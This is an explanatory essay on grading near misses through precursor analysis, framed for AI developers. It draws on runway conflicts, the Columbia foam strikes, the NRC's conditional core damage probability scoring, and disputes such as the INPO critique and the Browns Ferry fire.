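# Grading AI near misses with precursor analysis from nuclear power and aviation

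## What is a near miss, and why is it mistaken for a success?

A near miss is an event that could have ended in an accident but did not. Engineers and regulators study near misses because accidents in fields such as nuclear power and commercial aviation are too rare, and far too harmful, to be the main source of lessons. Near misses are much more common, and each one includes some of the events that lead to an accident, without the deaths. It is hard to work out how close a given event came to being an accident. AI developers now have the same difficulty when one of their systems does something dangerous and no harm follows.

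A pilot's account in *Callback*, the newsletter of a US aviation reporting scheme, gives a simple example of a near miss. The pilot was accelerating for take-off when "a shadow appeared" on the runway, cast by another aircraft landing immediately in front of him. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that the editors printed the story to draw attention to a hazard that pilots know well but still overlook.

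One reading of the event is that the system worked, because whatever mistake put both aircraft on the same runway caused no injuries or damage. The other is that the system nearly failed, because the aircraft would have collided if the timing had been slightly different. People involved could agree on every fact and still disagree about which reading is right.

The *end state* is the accident to which an analyst measures closeness, here a collision on the runway. The *initiating event* is the disturbance that starts a possible accident sequence, here the moment when two aircraft came to need the same stretch of runway. A *barrier* is anything that can stop the sequence before the accident, such as a controller who spots the conflict or good daylight. A *safeguard* is a barrier that somebody put in place for that purpose, such as the controller but not the daylight.

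A *precursor* is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to an accident, though it may not look alarming. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) gives the example of a nuclear plant whose emergency power system has failed. Nothing happens while the main supply works, but if it also fails, the hidden fault brings the plant closer to a meltdown.

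Gnoni and Saleh say that "precursor" and "near miss" have no agreed definitions. They treat a precursor as an accident sequence that stopped early, and reserve "near miss" for one that stopped close to its end. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) uses a deliberately broader definition of a precursor, which covers any condition, event or sequence that precedes and leads up to an accident. The American nuclear regulator uses the word only for events above a set level of severity.

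If the reporting threshold is too high, people may fail to report a serious event because nobody had anticipated its kind. Setting it too low swamps analysts with false alarms, and staff stop believing in the scheme. The committee also warned that it may be impossible to define precisely what to report in a technology that is new or immature, or that lacks a quantitative risk analysis.

### The chance of an accident, given what had gone wrong

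Suppose two aircraft have come into conflict on a runway, and only a pilot looking out of the window can still prevent a collision. To use invented figures, suppose the pilot would fail to see the other aircraft in time in 1 in 100 such conflicts in clear daylight, and in 1 in 2 in fog. If the pilot looks up in time on one clear morning and one foggy morning, and nobody is hurt, a record of outcomes alone will show two identical events. Yet once the conflict had arisen, a collision was 50 times as likely in the fog.

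To grade a near miss, the analyst estimates P(*A* | *F*), the probability of the accident *A* given *F*, the failures that occurred. If *F* also included the pilot's timely glance, which prevented the accident, the probability would be zero, and every near miss would score as perfectly safe. The analyst therefore holds the failures fixed and treats the successes as things that might have gone differently. The American nuclear regulator computes a probability of this kind, the conditional core damage probability, in which *A* is damage to a reactor core.

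An event with a low conditional probability can still be important if it happens often. If the clear-day conflict happened every week, it would lead to a collision about once in two years, compared with about once in twenty years for the foggy one if that happened once a decade. An organisation that ignored the weekly event on the assumption that pilots always see each other would be neglecting the larger of its two risks.

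It also matters what stopped the sequence. Some near misses end harmlessly because a planned barrier worked. Others are *lucky escapes*, which end harmlessly through chance or through a barrier nobody had planned on. An alarm that sounds as designed and makes a pilot brake is a reason for some confidence, but a gap of a few seconds between two aircraft is not. Tamuz reports a long-standing assumption in engineering that only chance separates near accidents from industrial accidents, which is too sweeping because it would make every near miss a lucky escape. Telling a lucky escape from a barrier that worked takes evidence about the barrier, and the harmless outcome provides very little.

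### How people read a lucky escape

There is experimental evidence that people judge near misses largely by their good outcomes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) used "near-miss" for an event in which chance helped avert failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the managers who had near misses much like those who had succeeded, and gave the managers who had failed significantly different ratings from both.

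Participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one. If chance separates the lucky manager from the failed one, a judgement of the managers' decisions should have put those two close together instead. Dillon and Tinsley regard this as a lost opportunity, because an organisation that does not hold a manager to account for a near miss gives both the manager and itself less reason to learn from it. The sample included people from NASA, so the result does not come only from students with no experience of such projects.

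In Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies, participants made decisions themselves instead of rating someone else. They entered daily operations in a simulation and could look up estimates of wheel damage. The paper's electronic companion reproduces the screens of one experiment, in which both groups received the same failure data and one group also received a paragraph about near misses. The participants were students who played for payoffs. Near-miss information led people to choose the riskier alternative, which Dillon and Tinsley attributed to a lower sense of risk.

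One defence of these participants is that surviving a hazard is evidence, if weak, that the hazard is smaller than feared, so a rational person should update on it. Suppose someone thinks a manoeuvre's failure rate is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 40 per cent, and so puts the probability of failure at 25 per cent. After one harmless attempt, Bayes' rule moves the odds between the two hypotheses from 50:50 to 60:40, and the expected probability of failure falls to 22 per cent. Someone who already knew the exact failure rate should not update at all.

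Dillon and Tinsley considered this defence by examining the role of Bayesian updating in their results. They concluded that people were lowering their *felt* risk, or how much the danger worried them, without necessarily lowering their estimate of the statistical probability of failure. Circulating the correct failure rate may therefore not cure complacency in an organisation, because staff may already know the rate. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that felt risk comes from quick association and the statistical estimate from following rules.

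A near miss can lead to complacency or caution, depending on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that when people saw a near miss as a disaster that was avoided, they underestimated the danger of the next hazardous situation and made riskier decisions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions. The scenarios involved a cruise, a household facing a hurricane, and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm, so the pattern is not specific to space missions.

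This result has two limits for anyone grading events. First, Tinsley and colleagues say in a footnote that they excluded last-minute heroic efforts to avert a crisis and studied only good outcomes that depended on chance. Their experiments therefore do not show how people respond when a skilled operator or a well-designed safeguard prevents the crisis. Second, seeing an event as something that "almost happened" makes people more careful but not more accurate. If a change of description can alarm readers, a vivid report may alarm them about an event that three sound safeguards were in place to stop. Sandman, a risk communication consultant who discussed this research in 2015, made a similar point about the researchers' labels "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, which he took to be ways of seeing a near miss more than kinds of near miss.

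Sandman called the research on near-miss perception unequivocal in showing that people are much more likely to find a near miss reassuring than alarming. His example was infection control in hospitals, where staff slip up, usually without harm, and learn that they can get away with mistakes. That lesson becomes dangerous when they face a pathogen such as Ebola, with which the same mistakes are more likely to cause harm. The experimental results are consistent, but they come from a small group of researchers. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people with information about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, even if they had a specific interest in risk. This extends the effect to a household financial decision, but it is not an independent replication, because the same three researchers ran the earlier experiments.

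There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, but it supports the same conclusion. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes work by Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, on in-flight anomalies from two decades of unmanned NASA missions. NASA was less likely to record near misses when its safety climate was poor. Reporting improved when leaders emphasised the project's significance and the priority of safety over other goals. Such records cannot isolate a cause as an experiment can, but they suggest that whether an organisation notices a near miss depends partly on what its leaders emphasise.

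### The foam that struck the space shuttle

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank during launch and struck the orbiter. Foam had been coming off for more than twenty years, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) documents the "avoided" reading in an organisation full of capable engineers.

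The shuttle's original design requirements prohibited shedding debris that could endanger the crew or the vehicle. Designers assumed that the orbiter's heat shield would meet only tiny impacts, below 0.006 foot-pounds, and parts of it were so delicate that a light press of a thumbnail marked them. On *Columbia*'s first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shield so badly that technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Photographs later showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available imagery. The Board found that as the orbiters kept landing safely, NASA's staff increasingly treated foam loss as a maintenance problem between flights.

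The largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge where the tank joined the orbiter. The ramp shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, and the seventh was *Columbia*'s last flight. After the first known case, in 1983, NASA opened an In-Flight Anomaly, a classification that required someone to resolve the problem, or show it to be harmless, before the next launch. Managers closed it once technicians had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork for the next flight did not mention correcting the cause, the loss of foam. After a 1992 flight with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, one NASA office closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk" while another concluded that the foam was not a safety issue.

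In October 2002, a piece of bipod foam measuring roughly 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the tank during the launch of *Atlantis* and hit the ring that attached a booster rocket to the tank. The safeguard was the requirement that foam stay on the tank, and it had failed. The foam missed the heat shield because of its path through the air, not because of another safeguard, so the event was a lucky escape. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classing it as an In-Flight Anomaly, as the agency had done with every earlier bipod loss it knew of. The responsible managers declined, asked for a study of the cause instead, and let the deadline slip until after *Columbia*'s planned return.

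A short run of safe landings can establish little about how dangerous foam loss is. Before *Columbia*'s last launch, shuttles had lost foam from the bipod area six times without harm, and NASA had noticed only four of those losses. If each loss had carried a one-in-five chance of destroying the shuttle, six harmless outcomes in a row would still have happened about a quarter of the time. This calculation is rough because it treats the six losses as alike, although the pieces ranged from 1 by 3 inches to about 26 by 10 inches.

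A case that is well known because it ended badly calls for caution. Sandman points out that nobody catalogues the near misses that no accident followed, so searching backwards from a disaster will nearly always turn up warnings that look obvious. The National Academy of Engineering's committee made the same point about hindsight bias. This objection applies less than usual to *Columbia*, because the foam violated a standard that NASA itself had set before the first flight, so it was clear before the accident that large debris exceeded what the heat shield could take.

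A method for grading near misses must take the failures in an event as given and estimate how likely they were to lead to an accident, using evidence about the barriers that doesn't depend on how the event turned out. Two events with the same failures and the same chance of an accident must get the same grade, even if one ended in a safe landing and the other in a wreck.

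## How does the American nuclear regulator score a near miss?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors, has run a programme for scoring near misses since 1979. Its analysts estimate the probability that an event at a nuclear plant would have ended in damage to the reactor core. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so a plant needs working pumps, and power to drive them, to cool the fuel for many hours. Most paths to core damage involve losing that cooling.

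The programme grew out of a review of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first *probabilistic risk assessment* of commercial nuclear plants. Such an assessment combines event trees and failure probabilities to estimate how often accidents will happen. An *event tree* is a diagram that starts from an initiating event and splits at each barrier into success and failure branches, until every path ends in either a safe core or a damaged one. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recounts how the NRC appointed the independent Lewis Committee to evaluate the study. In 1978 the committee recommended that the NRC make more use of events at real plants and apply the same kind of analysis to precursors as they occurred.

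The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a reactor core, made the recommendation urgent, and the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer. Sattison regards the timing as unfortunate. People wanted to know how likely another such accident was and how close other plants had come to one, so the programme ranked events by their conditional probability of core damage and neglected how often each kind of event occurred. In the previous section's runway example, such a ranking would miss that the frequent, low-scoring conflict was the larger risk.

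The early models were crude, with one set of event trees for each of the two American reactor designs and only four initiating events in each set. Plants have different equipment, and the failure of one pump is less serious where three others can do its job. Starting with its analyses of 1994 events, the programme has used models that represent the equipment of particular plants. At first, 75 of these models covered more than 100 reactors.

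### From an event report to a candidate

The law requires American plants to report any event that departs from the terms of their licence or that disables or weakens a safety function. NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and would notice a missing report, and the penalties are severe. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". The programme therefore depends much less than most reporting schemes on someone judging an event alarming enough to report.

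Staff at Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor to the NRC, compare each report with a list of criteria. The criteria in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) include unplanned shutdowns with complications, initiating events such as a loss of outside power or a leak of reactor coolant, and failures of safety systems. Reviewers must also keep any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage, which lets them catch kinds of events that the other criteria don't cover.

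The first screening removes about 85 per cent of reports. Of the 165 reports for 2024, reviewers removed 141 and passed the other 24 to the NRC's analysts (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

An analyst can often dismiss one of these candidates without a full study. If the score stays below the threshold even on pessimistic assumptions about how long a fault lasted and how much it disabled, the analyst doesn't need a more exact figure. In other cases, the equipment turns out to have been usable all along. In November 2023, staff at the Dresden plant found air in the pipes of a system that injects water into the reactor at high pressure, and declared the system inoperable. A later engineering evaluation found that it would still have worked, so the analyst screened the event out.

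An analyst maps each event that remains after this review onto the plant's risk model. The analyst works out what happened, compares it with the model, and adds anything important that the model leaves out. Breaking a rule does not automatically count as a failure in the model. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the NRC's handbook for its risk analysts, gives the example of an emergency diesel generator that must start and take up its electrical load within 10 seconds but takes 20. The plant may have to report this as a failure, but the analyst does not model it as one if 20 seconds is soon enough to prevent the accident. If a fault has made a component less reliable without disabling it, the analyst raises its failure probability.

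### Failures are certain, successes are not

When an initiating event has occurred, the score is the *conditional core damage probability*, or CCDP:

CCDP = P(core damage | initiating event, observed failures)

The analyst calculates the score by following every path through the event tree that ends in core damage, multiplying the failure probabilities along each path, and adding up the results. The score therefore depends heavily on the probabilities used. The NRC's handbook prescribes a convention for choosing them, called the "Failure Memory Approach". The analyst sets the probability of any failure that occurred to 1, and keeps the ordinary failure probability for each barrier that worked or that the event never tested.

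Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start. The second generator starts, and the core is never in danger. If the second generator had also failed, a backup pump that needs no electricity could have kept the core cool. If the pump had failed too, the grid might have come back in time. In this invented case, the probability of failure is 0.03 for the second generator and 0.05 for the pump, and the probability that power does not return in time is 0.2. The generator figure is realistic, since the NRC's handbook uses about 0.027 for the probability that a diesel generator fails while running.

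| After the first generator has failed | Probability | End of the path |
|---|---|---|
| The second generator works | 0.97 | Core safe |
| The second generator fails and the pump works | 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285 | Core safe |
| The generator and pump fail, and power returns in time | 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0012 | Core safe |
| The generator and pump fail, and power does not return in time | 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0003 | Core damage |

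The CCDP is 0.0003, or 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the analyst had treated the second generator's success as certain, its failure probability would have been zero instead of 0.03, and the CCDP would also have been zero, as with the pilot's glance in the runway example.

The score includes the chance that the second generator would have failed, even though it ran, because the score describes what would happen over many days that began with the same failures. The second generator would not work on about three in every hundred of those days. One more success barely changes that figure. If it came from three failures in 100 attempts to start, the success would lower it to three in 101, and the CCDP would fall from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.97 × 10⁻⁴.

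The analyst treats people's successes the same way. One example in the handbook is a pump with an oil leak that a worker could repair if they reached the pump room before the leak destroyed the pump. Even if a worker did arrive in time, the analyst has to include the probability of arriving too late.

The calculation treats the failures that occurred as certain, even if they were very unlikely. The CCDP measures how likely core damage was once the plant had lost outside power and a generator, and leaves out how rarely a plant gets into that position. If the first generator had still had its usual 0.03 chance of failing, the probability of core damage after a loss of outside power would have been 9 × 10⁻⁶. Its failure made core damage about 33 times as likely.

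That comparison assumes that the two generators fail independently. The NRC's software partly accounts for *common-cause failure*, in which several barriers fail for the same reason. Once one generator has failed, the software raises the probability that the remaining generators will fail.

### Credit for recovery, and the plant's reply

The analyst first calculates a score assuming the crew did not try to recover the failed equipment, and then considers what they could have done, since a real crew would try to stop an accident as it developed. The NRC's handbook distinguishes *recovery*, which restores a lost function by some other means, from *repair*, which fixes the broken part. For example, opening a valve by hand after its motor has failed is recovery, and replacing a failed circuit breaker is repair.

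Analysts give credit for an action only if the crew could have completed it before core damage. The crew would also need some sign that the action was necessary, enough people, and any required tools or spare parts. They would normally need a written procedure and training too. When two generators have failed, analysts normally give credit for restoring only one, because staff would concentrate on the easier repair.

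Any difficulty the crew had during the event lowers the estimated chance of repair, but a successful repair does not raise that chance to 100%. Suppose the crew in the invented case restarted the first generator, and the analyst judges that they would do so in time on half of such occasions. The CCDP then falls by half, to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

A second analyst and a branch chief check the work. If the event is a precursor, the NRC sends the preliminary analysis to the plant for a 30-day review. The programme has shown plants its analyses before publication since it studied the events of 1992, but under the rules in force until 2024 it sent only those that scored 10⁻⁴ or higher. The plant may correct the facts, challenge the model or point to equipment that the analyst overlooked, but it does not have to reply.

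A plant benefits from a lower score, so the NRC asks for documents. In one of its examples, a pump in the emergency feedwater system is unavailable, and the plant argues that a standby system could have supplied the water. The analyst gives credit for the standby system only if procedures for using it existed at the time, the operators had trained on it, and earlier analyses showed they would have had time to bring it into use. The plant must also consider whether using it would have drawn people away from repairing the failed equipment. Anything the plant installed after the event earns no credit.

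### Faults that nothing exposed

Many precursors involve no initiating event at all. A *degraded condition* is a period in which a safeguard would not have worked, although nothing called on it. Analysts score it by the *increase in core damage probability*, or ΔCDP, that it caused while it lasted:

ΔCDP ≈ (CDF with the fault − CDF without it) × *T*

Here CDF is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per year of operation, and *T* is the length of the fault in years. If a faulty generator raises a plant's core damage frequency by 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year and stays faulty for 94 days, the probability of core damage rises by 4 × 10⁻⁵ × 94/365, or about 10⁻⁵.

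The length of the fault is often uncertain, because a generator on standby may break weeks before anyone tries to start it. Suppose the generator in this example passed a test, failed the next one 90 days later, and took four days to repair. Under the NRC's handbook, the analyst counts all 94 days if the evidence shows that it broke at the end of the successful test, or if nobody can tell how it failed. If it could have broken at any time between the tests, such as through gradual corrosion, the analyst counts half the interval plus the repair, or 49 days. The score then falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Analysts normally count no more than one year, even for a design fault that has existed since the plant opened.

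Two faults that overlap can be far more dangerous than either would be alone. The NRC calls this a *windowed event*. In one example, a generator fails its monthly test and is found to have been unable to work for the past month. For five of those days, the plant's other generator was also out of service. In another, a plant shuts down routinely without needing one of its cooling pumps. Twenty days later the pump fails a test, and the investigation shows that it would also have failed on the day of the shutdown, so the plant had one barrier fewer that day than anyone knew.

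To score overlapping faults, the analyst divides the time into segments, calculates the risk for each, and adds the results. In one of the NRC's examples, a generator is faulty for 15 days, and for seven of them the other generator is down for maintenance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that losing one generator adds 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency and losing both adds 2 × 10⁻³. The eight days with one generator out contribute about 9 × 10⁻⁷, and the seven days with both out contribute about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst who scored the two outages separately, treating the other generator as available throughout each one, would get 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, about a sixteenth of the correct figure.

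The plant models already allow for some overlap, because they assume that each generator spends about 1.5 per cent of its time in testing or maintenance, or roughly 32 hours in three months. If one generator is faulty for three months and the other is down for 15 hours of that period, the analyst can leave the model as it is, because adding the 15 hours separately would count the same risk twice.

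A search of plant reports does not find every overlap. Plants do not usually have to report the failure of a single component when others can do the same job, and analysts search a plant's reports no more than a year back from the event. A report may also arrive after the analysis is complete. The NRC does not redo finished analyses, but it looks for overlaps again if the later report becomes a candidate itself. Inspection reports and conversations with the NRC's regional analysts reveal some of the missed overlaps.

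The NRC has a separate system for judging what inspectors find, which scores each of a plant's mistakes individually. The precursor programme considers everything that was wrong at the time, whether or not anyone was to blame, so it looks for overlaps between faults with unrelated causes. If a degraded condition involves no shutdown and no such overlap, the programme can adopt the inspection result without a second analysis. Eight of the ten precursors in Hunter's list for 2024 came from inspection findings, most of which have a colour instead of an exact score.

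### Where the lines fall

The NRC sorts scores into bands, each ten times as high as the last. Its public web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* lists these bands with the matching colours for inspection findings.

| CCDP or ΔCDP | Name in the programme | Colour of an inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not a precursor | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Precursor | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Precursor | Yellow |
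| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Important precursor | Red |
| 10⁻³ or higher | Significant precursor | Red |

The invented loss of power, at 3 × 10⁻⁴, would be an important precursor. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

The precursor threshold for initiating events can be higher than 10⁻⁶. Reactors shut down unexpectedly from time to time, and even a shutdown with all safety equipment in working order carries a small probability of core damage. To avoid counting such shutdowns as precursors, the NRC calculates the CCDP for an unrecoverable loss of the plant's main feedwater supply and the condenser that normally removes its heat, assuming all safety equipment is in working order. If the result is above 10⁻⁶, it becomes that plant's threshold for initiating events. An event at one plant can therefore be a precursor while an event with the same CCDP at another plant is not.

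### Two real events

On 6 February 1996, a transformer shorted out during a storm at Catawba 2, a reactor in South Carolina, and the plant lost outside power. The reactor had already shut down but was still hot. The NRC's programme description gives two explanations for why one of the two emergency generators wasn't powering its safety equipment. According to its heading, the generator was out of service for maintenance. According to the text below, both generators started, but the breaker connecting one of them to its safety equipment failed to close, and operators closed it 2 hours and 25 minutes later. The difference matters for recovery, because a crew may be able to close a breaker much sooner than they could reassemble a generator.

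The NRC scored the event at 2 × 10⁻³, or one chance in 500 of core damage, which made it a significant precursor. As in the invented case, the plant lost outside power and had one generator unavailable, but the score was almost seven times as high. An event's score also depends on the plant's other barriers and how likely each was to fail.

The event at Waterford, a plant in Louisiana, looked much more alarming. On 21 March 2024, a main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire also badly damaged a second transformer, which cut off outside power to one of the plant's two sets of safety equipment. A diesel generator then powered that set. The valves that control feedwater switched to manual and let in too much water, which cooled the reactor and lowered its pressure enough to trigger an emergency injection signal. Operators reduced the flow by hand,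 and the pressure recovered before the pumps injected any water. The plant's fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes.

The analyst modelled the event as a shutdown with the second transformer failed and one set of safety equipment without outside power. Hunter's summary does not list the feedwater trouble among the modelled failures. The CCDP was 6 × 10⁻⁶, and no other faults overlapped with the event. This was below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for initiating events, so the fire was not a precursor, although a degraded condition with the same score would have been one. The event at Catawba, which involved no fire, scored more than 300 times as high as Waterford's.

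Waterford is on the 2024 list of precursors, but for a different event. In October, one of its diesel generators failed during a 24-hour test, and the NRC counted the fault as having lasted 94 days. The failure had not led to harm in an emergency, and the plant did not file an event report. A preliminary finding above Green by NRC inspectors was enough to put the fault on the list.

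## How well has precursor scoring worked in nuclear power?

Precursor scores have been more useful for picking out serious events than for estimating how often accidents will happen. The programme's first report, published in 1982, attempted both. Analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a contractor, Science Applications, read summaries of about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, chose 529 for closer review and classed 169 as precursors. They then used the scores to estimate how often American reactors suffered severe core damage during that period. Sattison gives the result as 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, which would mean an accident about every four years in a fleet of 100 reactors.

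For 1980 and 1981, the same method produced 58 precursors and an estimate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, about a fourteenth of the earlier figure. Plants made many changes in those years in response to Three Mile Island. Sattison attributes the lower estimate to more reliable systems, extra protective features and weaker links between the failures within each event.

The search missed some events. According to the minutes of a subcommittee of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS, 1983), the analysts reread a tenth of the report summaries and found four more precursors. They estimated that they had found 83 per cent of the total.

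### The industry's objections

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, published a detailed critique of the study in September 1982. Science Applications, which had done much of the original work, then asked a separate team of its own staff to assess the study and the criticisms of it. The team's report, *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497 "Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents"* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), is therefore not fully independent, but it includes both sides' figures.

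INPO objected that the plants' reports were incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. It also argued that the study had counted partial failures as total ones and had included faults that tests had caught straight after maintenance. These objections mattered because the study had used the same small set of reports to estimate how often safety systems fail. For the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies cooling water when the main supply stops, the study put the probability of failure on demand at 1.1 × 10⁻³, five times INPO's figure. Its figure for the system that lowers the pressure in a boiling-water reactor was nine times INPO's.

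The two groups also disagreed about how much credit to give a crew for recovering from failures. Their largest dispute was over the fire at Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama, on 22 March 1975. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to a seal where cables passed through a wall. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Its operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure, which let them feed in water with low-pressure pumps that normally served the power-generating side of the plant. They later lost control of the relief valves for more than three hours.

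The study scored the fire at 0.39, and INPO scored it below 0.0036. Most of the difference came from three judgements about which functions would have failed.

| Function | Probability of failure in the study | Probability of failure according to INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Injecting water at high pressure | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the reactor's pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Injecting water at low pressure | 0.1 | 0.01 |

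Core damage required high-pressure injection to fail, and then at least one of the other two functions. With INPO's figures, the probability is 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035, which is close to INPO's published limit. The same calculation with the study's figures gives 0.33. The study's event tree also had a later step for long-term cooling.

INPO had a good case against the study's figure of 1.0. One pump that drives the reactor's control rods kept running throughout the fire and supplied about 100 gallons of water a minute at high pressure. By one calculation, a flow of about 218 gallons a minute, starting 40 minutes after shutdown, would have kept the core covered. Basin and colleagues note that the operators could have raised the flow to about 225 gallons a minute by opening one valve.

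But the operators did not open that valve, and although the pump was a barrier, nobody had installed it as an emergency cooling system. A figure as low as 0.05 is right only if a crew in the middle of a serious fire would nearly always find and use such an improvised source of water, or repair another system in time. Under the NRC's present rules, a plant would get this much credit only if it showed that it had procedures and training for the action at the time. The true score is probably between the two, which differ by more than a factor of 100. The NRC still lists the fire at 4 × 10⁻¹, the highest score of any event that did not damage a core.

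INPO rescored most of the study's 52 highest-ranked events and lowered the scores of all but one of the near misses among them. Its scores for these near misses total at most about 0.03, compared with 0.93 in the study. Dividing by the 432 reactor-years that the study covered gives an accident rate of at most 7 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, instead of 2.1 × 10⁻³. Neither total includes Three Mile Island, which both groups scored at 1.

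Basin and colleagues concluded that the study's scores were good enough for ranking events but should not be read as accurate probabilities. They attributed much of the gap to consistent differences in judgement between the two groups of experts. But the rankings also differed. Rancho Seco, a California plant where a failed power supply left the crew with misleading instruments in 1978, came third in the study and sixteenth in INPO's list.

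### Adding up the scores

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, set out the reasoning behind an accident rate based on precursors. If each event had some probability of ending in core damage, the sum of those probabilities approximates the number of accidents to be expected from all the events together. Dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a rate:

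accident rate ≈ (CCDP₁ + CCDP₂ + … + CCDPₙ) / reactor-years

The 52 highest scores in the first study add up to about 1.94. Dividing this by 432 reactor-years gives 4.5 × 10⁻³, the top of the study's published range. The bottom of the range, 1.7 × 10⁻³, reflects a rough correction for counting the same risk more than once. Just three events, at Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, contribute 1.64 of the 1.94, or about 85 per cent.

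The total needs correcting because analysts treat failures as certain and successes as uncertain. This rule makes sense for one event but inflates the sum for many. Suppose plants lose outside power 50 times, and their backup generators fail in one of every 50 such losses, causing core damage. On average, these 50 events will include one accident. The analyst scores that accident at 1 and each of the 49 harmless events at 0.02, because the generators might have failed then too. The total is 1.98, almost twice the true figure.

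INPO objected to this mixture of actual failures with the probabilities of failures that had not happened. Three Mile Island is the clearest case, because its score of 1 makes up more than half of the study's total. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the relief valve, which stuck open there, might have closed, and that the same initial circumstances would not always end in core damage. Basin and colleagues suggested treating only the early part of the accident as given and assigning ordinary probabilities to the failures that followed. In the invented example, that means scoring all 50 losses of power at 0.02, including the one that became an accident, which gives the correct total of 1.

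Adding the scores for degraded conditions to those for initiating events can count the same risk twice in another way. The score for a loss of power includes the chance that the generator is broken, and the score for a broken generator includes the chance of losing power before someone repairs it, so both count the same accident. A member of the NRC's staff told the advisory subcommittee that sorting events into precursors and "complementary" events would remove the overcounting. One way to do this would be to include the losses of power in the total and leave out the broken generators.

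Even after correction, the estimate for 1969–1979 adds little to the accident record. One accident in 432 reactor-years is a rate of 2.3 × 10⁻³, the same figure Sattison gives for the whole study. Precursors are more useful for a period with no accidents, such as 1980–1981, because a simple count of accidents would put the rate at zero. The absence of the three worst events from the later data explains only part of the fall between the two periods. The other 49 high-scoring events of 1969–1979 add up to about 0.3, or 7 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year without correction, about four times the later estimate.

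No American power reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island, which provides a rough check on the estimates. If about 100 reactors ran for 40 years at the rate estimated for 1969–1979, they would have about nine core-damage accidents on average, and the probability of none would be about 1 in 10,000, so the early rate clearly did not persist. At the rate estimated for 1980–1981, they would have 0.6 accidents on average, and the probability of none would be about a half. The record is therefore consistent with the later estimate, but it would also be consistent with a rate ten times lower.

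Wheatley and colleagues used precursors to estimate that the American accident rate fell about a hundredfold after 1979, to less than 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. They call their analysis rough and say it assumes the precursor data are complete and representative. One of the four researchers works at a Swiss nuclear plant.

### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, closed a valve that supplied water to one of its steam generators. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system then opened nine times in quick succession and stuck open, and coolant escaped. The emergency pumps began to replace the lost water, but the operators cut back the flow. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators there also cut back the flow, and the core was badly damaged.

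The NRC lists the Davis-Besse event at 10⁻³, a four-hundredth of the score for Browns Ferry. If stuck valves of this kind led to core damage only once in 1,000 times, the chance of at least one accident in two such events would be about 1 in 500. The accident at Three Mile Island therefore makes 10⁻³ look much too low, even though one accident doesn't prove the score wrong and the comparison isn't exact. Three Mile Island had a further fault, closed valves in its auxiliary feedwater system, and people compare the two events only because the second ended badly.

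The minutes of the ACRS meeting give one reason for this. When the NRC's staff raised the case, Minarick, one of the study's two authors, replied that the plant's report had included too little about the cut in emergency injection. The analysts therefore did not know about the mistake and could not score it.

Another likely reason is the failure data. The event tree for a coolant leak included a branch for the failure of high-pressure injection, but the study had estimated failure probabilities largely from equipment tests, which don't measure how often a crew will switch off a working pump. Suppose, with invented figures, that the injection system breaks down once in 1,000 uses, but that a crew with misleading instruments wrongly stops it once in 20 uses and doesn't correct the mistake in time. An analyst who considers only the equipment would put the probability of core damage at 0.001,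 when it is about 0.05.

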